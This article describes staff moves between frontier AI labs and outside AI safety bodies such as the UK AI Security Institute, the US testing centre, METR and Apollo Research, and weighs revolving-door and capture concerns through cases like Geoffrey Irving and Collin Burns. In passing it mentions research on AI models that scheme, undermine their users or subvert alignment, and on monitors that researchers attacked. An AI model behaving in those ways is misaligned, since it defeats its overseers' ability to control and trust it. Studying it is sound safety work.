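# Staff moves between frontier AI labs and outside AI safety bodies

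## The labs, the outside bodies and the routes between them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A much smaller group of outside safety organisations tests those models for dangerous abilities, reviews the companies' claims about their safeguards, and researches how to keep AI systems under human control. Staff move between the labs and these outside bodies in both directions.

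Staff moves matter because the outside bodies are supposed to check the labs, and much of the knowledge needed to do so exists only inside the labs. Could an outside body find enough expertise without hiring people who learned the work at a frontier lab? And do examiners propose different safety norms when they have worked beside the people they examine, have friends among them and may work beside them again?

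### The outside bodies

Outside bodies come in three kinds, with loose borders between them: government institutes, evaluators and nonprofits.

A government institute studies AI for a state. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers and pays for outside research. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

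Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It has no permanent head. The government hired Collin Burns as director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

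Evaluators are groups outside labs and governments that test AI models or review labs' safety claims. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. Apollo, which is not a nonprofit, announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026) that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose alongside profit. It now markets a tool for monitoring AI agents.

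Other nonprofits do research or policy work and test models only incidentally, if at all. Of these, Redwood Research, a Californian group, appears most often in the cases below. It works on "AI control", which means finding ways to get useful work out of an AI model safely even if the model is trying to undermine its users.

### The routes

The best-known route is from a lab to an existing outside body. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left DeepMind for the UK institute in December 2023 and started there the following April. Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction in November 2025, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, to help design the character of its model Claude.

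Some people leave a lab, find no outside body doing the work they want done, and start one. Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, on 15 January 2026. Fortune (2026) summed up its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says the institute wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become "effective and universal". He traces the idea to his time at OpenAI, where he told Fortune he had learned that the companies were working out the norms for this sort of thing themselves, a remark also quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Founders have more say than recruits because they pick the first staff and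 decide what the organisation is for.

Departing lab staff have also founded new labs. Seven former OpenAI employees, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021, according to the Longterm Wiki. Former colleagues have therefore worked at the two rival companies since Anthropic began.

The newest route is temporary placement, in which an embedded evaluator works inside a lab for a time while still employed by an outside body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that frontier labs promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators see how they train, test and deploy their models, with access close to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending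 six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether training encourages this.

How close the pilot comes to the promise is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It argued that many risks now depend on how a company uses its models internally, and that tests through an external interface cannot detect those risks. But an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for years can develop the familiarity with them that critics of the revolving door worry about, even if the company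 never offers the evaluator a job.

Evaluators have tried to set terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are set times after a job during which a person may not take certain work or contact former colleagues on business.

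### Why people move

Money mainly draws people towards the labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described a small group of researchers who can command extraordinary pay, some of whom wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing. Some also fear they have little time left to earn this much, because AI may soon automate much of their work. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. Axios was writing about moves between labs, but the pay gap is surely wider between a lab and the US centre, whose entire budget is $10 million.

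The labs also offer things researchers cannot get elsewhere. Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power and influence over what gets built. For safety researchers, the draw is often access to unreleased models. Irving writes in the 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI* that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the newest models' internals or full-scale training runs.

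Freedom to publish and speak should draw staff away from labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith says he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he adds that he speaks only for himself. Yet leaving a lab does not guarantee this freedom. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Apollo had to obtain OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the limits of its own access, which it treated as an essential part of the pilot.

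The reason people give most readily for joining a government is public purpose. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that he could do more good in technical work close to policy because it was even shorter of senior people than safety teams at labs were. His more personal reason was that safety work at a lab also speeds up AI progress, and he had been uneasy with the arguments for accepting this.

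On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and his post went viral (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Two days later Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team for METR, published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), in which he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

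Nearly all of this evidence is what people chose to say about themselves, in posts that past and future colleagues were certain to read. The posts are fair evidence of why people moved, but better evidence of what they want others to believe. They probably understate money, since few people will write that they moved for the shares.

### Three ways a move can change an overseer

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Critics fear it will lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

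Both terms come from older industries and fit this one imperfectly. METR doesn't issue licences, so it can't withhold one, and the US centre began by working with labs that voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. Such bodies have influence because governments read their results and labs sometimes adopt their ideas. METR prototyped a scheme in which a developer adds safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. A captured evaluator would therefore run the wrong tests, word a finding gently, or propose a standard that the labs were going to meet anyway, rather than approve an illegal product.

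Recruits from frontier labs bring useful expertise. Someone who has worked on a frontier model knows how training runs go wrong, how to get the best performance out of a model, and which internal documents to ask for. If this is the main effect of hiring from labs, bodies with lab-trained staff should find problems that similar bodies without them miss. The gap should be large for work that depends on inside knowledge, such as judging a training process, and small for work that a good biologist or security tester could do without lab experience. It should also shrink with each year since the person left the lab, because lab methods change fast.

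Career incentives act on people who have not moved yet. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to go easy on Anthropic this year. To detect this, a researcher would need a dated record of who wrote which findings, matched to the jobs those people took later. If the incentive softens findings, testers who later joined a lab should have been milder about that lab than about its rivals, and milder than colleagues who stayed put. A long cooling-off period should weaken the pattern. The test would still be imperfect because ambition can also make a tester harsher, since finding an embarrassing flaw is a good way to impress the company that has to fix it.

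Cultural capture happens through shared assumptions, status and friendship, and doesn't require ambition, a bargain or payment. Someone who has spent years at a lab may take it for granted that the next model will be built and that the open question is how to build it safely. In a rare first-hand account, Irving says that when he left DeepMind he believed most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside a developer. He now calls that a bad take, which he held with his "AI lab blinders on", and attributes the narrowness of safety work at the companies partly to "groupthink". This is one person's recollection, and it also suggests that people can shed such assumptions.

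Cultural capture should make people mild towards all the labs, or blind to the same problems at all of them, whereas career incentives should mainly affect how they treat a likely employer. Signs of cultural capture should also appear in people who will never return to a lab, and in people who never worked at one but belong to the same circle of friends. The best test would give the same facts to lab-trained staff and to people from fields such as aviation safety or financial audit, and compare the rules they propose. But people choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so a METR employee and a friend at Anthropic may have shared an outlook before either took their job, and only what each of them wrote beforehand could show whether they did.

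The shared outlook is sometimes uncomfortable for the labs. Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they build. Recruits who bring that fear to an outside body may well make it stricter about catastrophic risks, but also less attentive to harms that people inside the labs seldom discuss.

An outside body might soften a report to protect its access to a lab's models, even if nobody on its staff had ever worked at a lab. The UK institute relies on the companies for early access to their models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they provide it with large amounts of free model usage. Any study of staff moves would have to control for this dependence on access.

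### What the data cannot show

No official record of these moves exists, so counts rely on CVs, personal announcements and news reports, and the results are poor. Keenable, which publishes automated scans of web coverage, has produced two counts of researchers' moves between frontier labs since January 2025. *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* found 38 up to 20 August 2026. *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* found 21 up to 1 September, with a warning that this is a minimum and "not a census". The first total is nearly double the second, although the periods are almost the same. Neither scan covers moves to or from outside bodies, which get less press coverage.

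Counts of this kind include famous people and miss the rest. Axios reported that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which suggests that far more people change jobs than the few dozen named in the news. The outside bodies' own websites give little information about where their staff worked before. The UK institute describes its leaders' careers at OpenAI and DeepMind, but says only that its 100-odd technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. METR lists its staff by name, without their previous employers. Nobody can yet say what share of either organisation's staff has worked at a frontier lab, or whether that share is rising.

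## The UK AI Security Institute and its hires from the labs

In June 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was the only frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new Frontier AI Taskforce that month, and the government turned the taskforce into the UK institute in November. Three years later the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

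### Hiring from scratch

Hogarth tracked his progress by the combined years of frontier AI experience on his research team. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), from September, put the total at more than 50 years, up from the three that Rajkumar had brought. Its second report (2023), seven weeks later, gave 150 years. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the February report, gave 168 years and 23 technical researchers, with a target of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the technical team at over 30 in May.

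None of these reports defines "frontier experience". Academic research presumably counted, since Rajkumar came from a PhD. The early recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, but also at the outside groups Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first research director, Yarin Gal, was an Oxford academic who kept his university post.

Hogarth said the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join the government. He could not match the labs' pay, and he thought the labs' prestige and the chance to learn there attracted people almost as much. In July 2023, when he and Rajkumar were making their first hires, one potential recruit expected them to find capable staff but doubted they would ever hire "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth recounted this in February 2024, when he announced that Irving was joining.

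Irving had led safety work at two frontier labs, running the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Before that, he co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems. His best-known idea is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that are too hard to check alone. He had eight years of experience in machine learning, close to the team's average of about seven, if the 168 years Hogarth cited belonged to the 23 researchers.

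Hogarth clearly wanted things that his measure left out, including Irving's ability to attract other people. Right after the announcement, he invited applications from anyone who would love to work with Irving, Gal, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Two of the four came from a university, so a recruit could evidently attract others without having worked at a lab, though probably not every kind of researcher.

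Normal civil service recruitment was too slow for these people, who expected to start about a week after applying. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, describes how the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute fill some posts without open competition from 2024 because the skills "could not be found across government". Under a "class approval", the institute can hire several people within set limits without asking the commission about each one. Candidates still have multiple technical and behavioural interviews.

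The exemption solved a problem, but it also made personal contacts matter more. Hogarth had already thanked AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area for telling their networks to join, and others for using their goodwill with company leaders to help the unit. Recruiting this way will probably attract people who already share many of the labs' ideas about AI risk, even if they have never worked at one.

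These contracts are also short. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute hired at senior pay levels between April and October 2025, all on 24-month terms. They include a head of alignment, a head of testing and several engineers. Someone on a two-year contract that may not be renewed has to think about the next job almost from the start, and the labs are obvious employers for people with these skills. Permanent staff would have less reason to worry about pleasing the labs.

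### Pay and previous employers

Technical staff receive a civil service salary with a large allowance on top. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers and engineers, gives these ranges:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
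| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The AI Security Institute adds a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary. Its advertisement for the top job, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the director might earn only £17,500 more than the institute's best-paid engineers, or less.

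These salaries are good for the British government but very low for the AI industry. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. That should screen out people who mainly want money, which is reassuring in an overseer. But some staff described their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they may return to industry. The pay cut is also easier to bear for someone who has already spent a few years on a lab salary.

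The institute has not published a breakdown of its staff by former employer, and outsiders would struggle to make one. In a freedom-of-information response about hires in the summer of 2024, officials withheld the names of everyone below the senior civil service as personal data. The commission's list of senior appointees gives names and job titles but not previous employers. The Star mentions that staff came from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, but gives no proportions.

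No director of the institute is known to have come from a frontier lab. The first, Oliver Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's office. Adam Beaumont, who replaced him in autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described his arrival as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August 2026 that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. His successor, Henry de Zoete, was a long-standing government adviser who had also founded a consumer start-up.

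People from government ran the organisation, while Irving and Leung, from the labs, held two of its main scientific and technical posts. Two of the three leaders from elsewhere also had ties to the labs. Summerfield had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, and Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic who sold his stake after joining the government. The third, Beaumont, has no known connection to a lab and stayed for less than a year.

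Rumman Chowdhury's short stay is weak evidence that people close to the labs had pushed social harms aside, because the institute kept working on the subject after she left. Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, agreed in October 2023 to become a research director. By February 2024 Hogarth was writing that she and the institute would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on her other projects. In the same report, he announced that Summerfield would lead work on societal impacts.

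### Jade Leung

Leung has an Oxford doctorate in AI governance. At OpenAI she led work on how to govern very advanced AI, including regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models. She joined the British government in October 2023 and was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. She split her time between Downing Street and the institute, and reported directly to Starmer and the science secretary, according to Markson (2025) in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

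The government could probably have found much of Leung's expertise outside OpenAI. Universities and think tanks also train people to study AI regulation, and she had studied it at Oxford. Working at a lab also shows people how a company makes decisions about safety, including which rules its managers would accept, which they would resist, and which would change nothing. This knowledge is hard to get from published papers, and it is useful to a government negotiating with the same company.

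Critics of the revolving door also have more reason to worry about her career than about Irving's. At OpenAI she worked on how governments should regulate companies like OpenAI, and she then advised a government on AI. Checking for OpenAI's influence would require comparing her advice with the company's position at the time, but advice to a prime minister rarely becomes public.

Leung's job in Downing Street could also explain any mildness in that advice. It included helping Britain profit from AI, which could easily make an adviser gentler towards AI companies than loyalty to an employer she had left three years earlier would. When she stepped back in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute, and also for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres.

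### Geoffrey Irving's two accounts

Irving wrote an essay about the institute after joining and another as he prepared to leave. Both contain evidence about what the institute gained from hiring him.

The institute was already testing companies' models before release by February 2024, two months before Irving began work there. Irving recalls asking, while he was deciding whether to join, what he would do there if evaluations were already covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. In 2026, the team that breaks through models' safeguards was led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who had not come from a lab. He had chosen the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard.

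Irving's main addition was research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. He focused at first on the risk that people might lose control of an AI system. When institute researchers began to study AI control, no developer had control defences in place, so the researchers simulated defences and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, according to *Reflections on AISI*.

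Experience at a lab probably helps more with safety cases than with breaking safeguards, because a good safety case depends on how the developer trains and supervises its model. The Star reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. A former lab researcher will remember some of this, but that knowledge will soon be out of date. The institute could have tested for dangerous abilities without Irving, but it would probably have been slower to ask how a lab could show that a powerful model was under control.

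#### The wording of the Seoul commitments

In his leaving essay, Irving says someone asked him within days of his arrival to help word the Seoul commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. His job was to make sure the technical details were right. He then went to Seoul with the British delegation.

The request suggests that officials did not fully trust their own command of the details. They already had about 30 technical researchers, and Leung had worked on safety protocols at OpenAI, but they still wanted Irving to check the text. This fits the view that knowledge of the labs was scarce in government, but people who have just hired a famous expert also tend to ask him to review whatever they are working on. Irving doesn't say what he changed, or whether anyone else could have made the same corrections.

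The episode also matters for independence because Irving had left DeepMind only a few months before he helped word promises for companies like it. His experience would have helped him spot a clause that sounded demanding but required nothing new, or one that no lab could honestly carry out. It might also have made the labs' existing practice seem like the natural limit of what to ask for. Comparing the drafts from before and after his comments could show which happened. Without them, the episode is good evidence that a recent lab employee had access to the text, but not that he made it weaker or stronger.

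#### The "AI lab blinders"

Irving also admits that "AI lab blinders" made him underrate research outside the companies. He now thinks the mistake was understandable, because researchers at a lab do the work that goes best there and can easily come to think it is the only work that matters.

If he is right, the same experience produces both expertise and a narrow outlook. People who spend years on the problems a lab is best equipped to study will know those problems very well, but will also tend to think they are the important ones. An outside body that hires such people should expect to inherit some of the labs' research priorities, even if none of its staff feel loyal to a former employer.

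His joining essay partly confirms his memory. In it he contrasted "direct technical work" on safety with the policy-driven technical work he was doing at the institute, and he called the change a significant shift. He seems to have thought he was moving away from the main research. But he did not write that such research belonged mostly inside labs, and by the time he wrote the essay he was already spending most of his time on safety cases, so his view of where safety research could be done may have broadened quickly.

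Irving also wrote in the joining essay that most employees and leaders at the labs mean well, but that market forces push them to put speed before caution. This implies that governments should help the companies coordinate. Someone who distrusted the companies' leaders would be more likely to start with inspections and penalties. Irving may well be right about his former colleagues, but one would also expect this view from someone who liked them. Nearly everyone he consulted advised him to make the move, so his circle seems to have regarded government work as part of a shared effort and not as a change of sides.

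Irving is a good witness to what he himself believed, but a weaker one on "groupthink" across the labs, since he can speak from experience only of the teams he knew, and his evidence is a few years old. An employee who admits to a past mistake usually earns some extra trust. Irving's admission deserves less of it because he was about to start a nonprofit, and the admission supports the case for funding it, which is that the labs have neglected promising kinds of safety research.

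Neither essay shows that his outlook affected a test result or a recommendation. To establish that, someone would have to compare the institute's choice of research under him with that of a similar body whose chief scientist had never worked at a lab. Accounts from colleagues who disagreed with him would also help.

### Where people went next

Irving started a nonprofit rather than return to a lab. He and six co-founders launched it in Berkeley, California, in June 2026 as Sequent, and it is now called Resolution. It looks for theoretical as well as experimental reasons to be confident that an advanced AI system will do what people intend. Irving planned to keep an advisory role at the institute.

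Resolution's founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them easier access to models, but gave two reasons for staying out. The first was that "we might need to yell", meaning that if they found the problem was harder than people hoped, they could say so more loudly from outside. The second was that labs pull researchers towards urgent work on current systems, whatever they were promised when they joined. Critics raise the same worries about independence, but here they come from people who, in Irving's case, know the labs well. Resolution still wants to collaborate with the labs and expects to need access to their unreleased models.

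The institute immediately lost more people, in this case to Resolution, a well-funded nonprofit, rather than to a lab. Two of Resolution's co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and other members of the team followed them. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it will not match the shares that labs offer.

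Holness-Tofts's career also shows that a count of former lab employees would reveal little about shared outlook. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists no earlier jobs at a lab. He had built a headhunting tool at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which has placed more than 50 people in AI safety and governance, and he had helped write an introductory course on effective altruism, the movement for doing good by careful reasoning. He belonged to a community that supplies recruits to both labs and outside bodies, so a ban on hiring from labs would not have kept that community's ideas out of the institute.

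Most other well-known staff who left also stayed out of the labs. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the research programme, returned to university work and advocacy in early 2024. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, moved to the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Leung left both her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would remain as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

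The prominent exception is Matt Clifford, who was never on the institute's staff. He was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and the Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2025, when Leung succeeded him. In September 2026 he resigned as chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, after taking a job at Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted a select committee chair as saying that "questions remain".

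Neither his case nor the others show whether institute staff usually end up at labs. Some researchers have left the institute for OpenAI, and junior staff can change jobs without any announcement. Paid advice to a lab would be even harder to spot, because an adviser can give it without leaving another job.

By the end of September 2026, the institute had lost its chief scientist, interim director and full-time chief technology officer within a few months. It had already advertised for a chief research officer to lead it alongside the director. The *Chief Research Officer* notice called for a significant body of original research in frontier AI, and enough credibility to deal directly with the labs while keeping the independence of a public institution. It did not require lab experience, so a professor could qualify. But many of the strongest candidates would have worked at a lab, because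 a lot of frontier research happens there.

The institute has no legal power to demand models, and its credibility and years of good relations with the labs do not guarantee access. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

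## The US testing centre and the removal of Collin Burns

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. As in Britain, a government official ran it and a former lab researcher took a senior technical post. But in Washington, recruits' past employers became a political issue, and in April 2026 Collin Burns lost the top job within days, apparently because of where he had worked.

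### Paul Christiano and the NIST scientists

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic policy adviser to President Biden. An official told TIME that she had worked from the beginning on Biden's executive order on AI, which set out much of the institute's work. When she was appointed in February 2024, the institute still needed someone to design its tests.

In March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that Paul Christiano was about to get a senior post and that NIST staff had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had supposedly ordered the appointment herself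 and that the department had rushed it through without telling people. Neither complaint was about OpenAI, where Christiano had once worked.

The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge, and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. The following month, Ars Technica treated the opposition as rumour and called VentureBeat's report controversial, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

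Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only outside expert VentureBeat quoted by name, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He thought a quick hire deserved celebration because the executive order set tight deadlines, but he also understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be uneasy about a programme for testing hypothetical risks. Some discontent at NIST therefore seems likely, but nobody has shown that it was widespread.

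NIST had already faced criticism for working too privately with people from the effective altruism movement. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its AI safety grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to the movement.

Raimondo confirmed Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April. His job, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that threaten national security. At OpenAI he had led the language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He learned much of what the new job required after leaving OpenAI,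 when he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started the model-testing project there that became METR. He also contributed to the first responsible scaling policies, the labs' published promises to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous.

So the government got an experienced evaluator who had learned one skill at a lab and practised another outside the labs. The four people Raimondo announced alongside him came from universities and other parts of the government.

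Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and had by then served under two presidents. His critics had feared that his beliefs would distort the science. That is hard to test, because the executive order had already directed the institute to work on the weapons risks that most concern people who share those beliefs. A better test would be whether he neglected duties that interested him less.

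### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later joined Anthropic as Head of Beneficial Deployments and, according to her biography at Concordia, works to ensure that AI benefits everyone.

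Kelly had not come from a lab, so a ban on hiring from labs would not have affected her, but a cooling-off period might have. Critics of the revolving door worry about officials who negotiate with a company and later take a job there, even if they never thought about the job while in office.

There is no sign that Kelly favoured Anthropic. She made the same kind of agreement with its main rival, and both agreements gave government testers access to unreleased models. A change of president also gave her an ordinary reason to leave. To rule out favouritism, an investigator would have to compare the terms of the two agreements and find out when she first discussed a job with Anthropic.

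In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation, pro-science". Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

By early 2026, conservatives were citing staff moves from Biden's government to Anthropic as evidence against the company. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* included the complaint that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* alleged that Jason Matheny, a Biden technology adviser, had used a little-known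 law to hire staff who then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic.

These allegations describe people in the same circle, which is a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that anyone did Anthropic a favour. People who already believed in AI regulation would have pushed for it without prompting from the company, and might later have wanted to work there for the same reason.

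### Collin Burns's four days

By the time Burns was chosen, Anthropic had been fighting the administration for about two months. The company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive until the end of the week to agree, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

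Other parts of the government still wanted to deal with Anthropic. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because it was so good at hacking. On Friday 17 April, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would discuss Mythos with Dario Amodei. The Washington Examiner published its allegations the same morning.

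Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, seems to have started as director around Monday 20 April. This date is an estimate based on his four days in the job and the news of his replacement, which was public by Thursday 23 April. That day, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the Daily Signal that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall instead. On Friday the Washington Post reported that the White House had forced Burns out.

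The published accounts differ over who made the decision and why. The Post reported, according to a later summary in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reported that the White House stepped in, but attributed the removal only "in part" to hostility towards the company. According to the Commerce Department, it chose Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

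Both versions could be true, because a director in his first week is still being onboarded and the department's statement does not explain why it sought someone else. Burns's status was also uncertain. The Daily Signal first wrote that he would leave the centre, then revised the story to say that Commerce had chosen him but then changed its mind.

The anonymous account explains the timing better, because an employer that prefers another candidate usually decides this before the first one starts work. Commerce must have known where Burns had worked, but it and the White House were not coordinating well, which could explain why the White House still had to "realise" it. A White House official complained about this poor coordination later in the year.

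Later articles add little evidence. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, for example, stated as fact that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, but cited no new source. The claim about motive still depends mainly on unnamed sources and suggestive timing. It is probably right, though hostility to Anthropic may not have been the only reason.

### Chris Fall's three months

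Fall had run a large scientific organisation, the Energy Department's Office of Science, in Trump's first term, and he had no known ties to Anthropic. In May he announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements that month and did not say why.

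In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said some officials believed this gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Journal also reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order.

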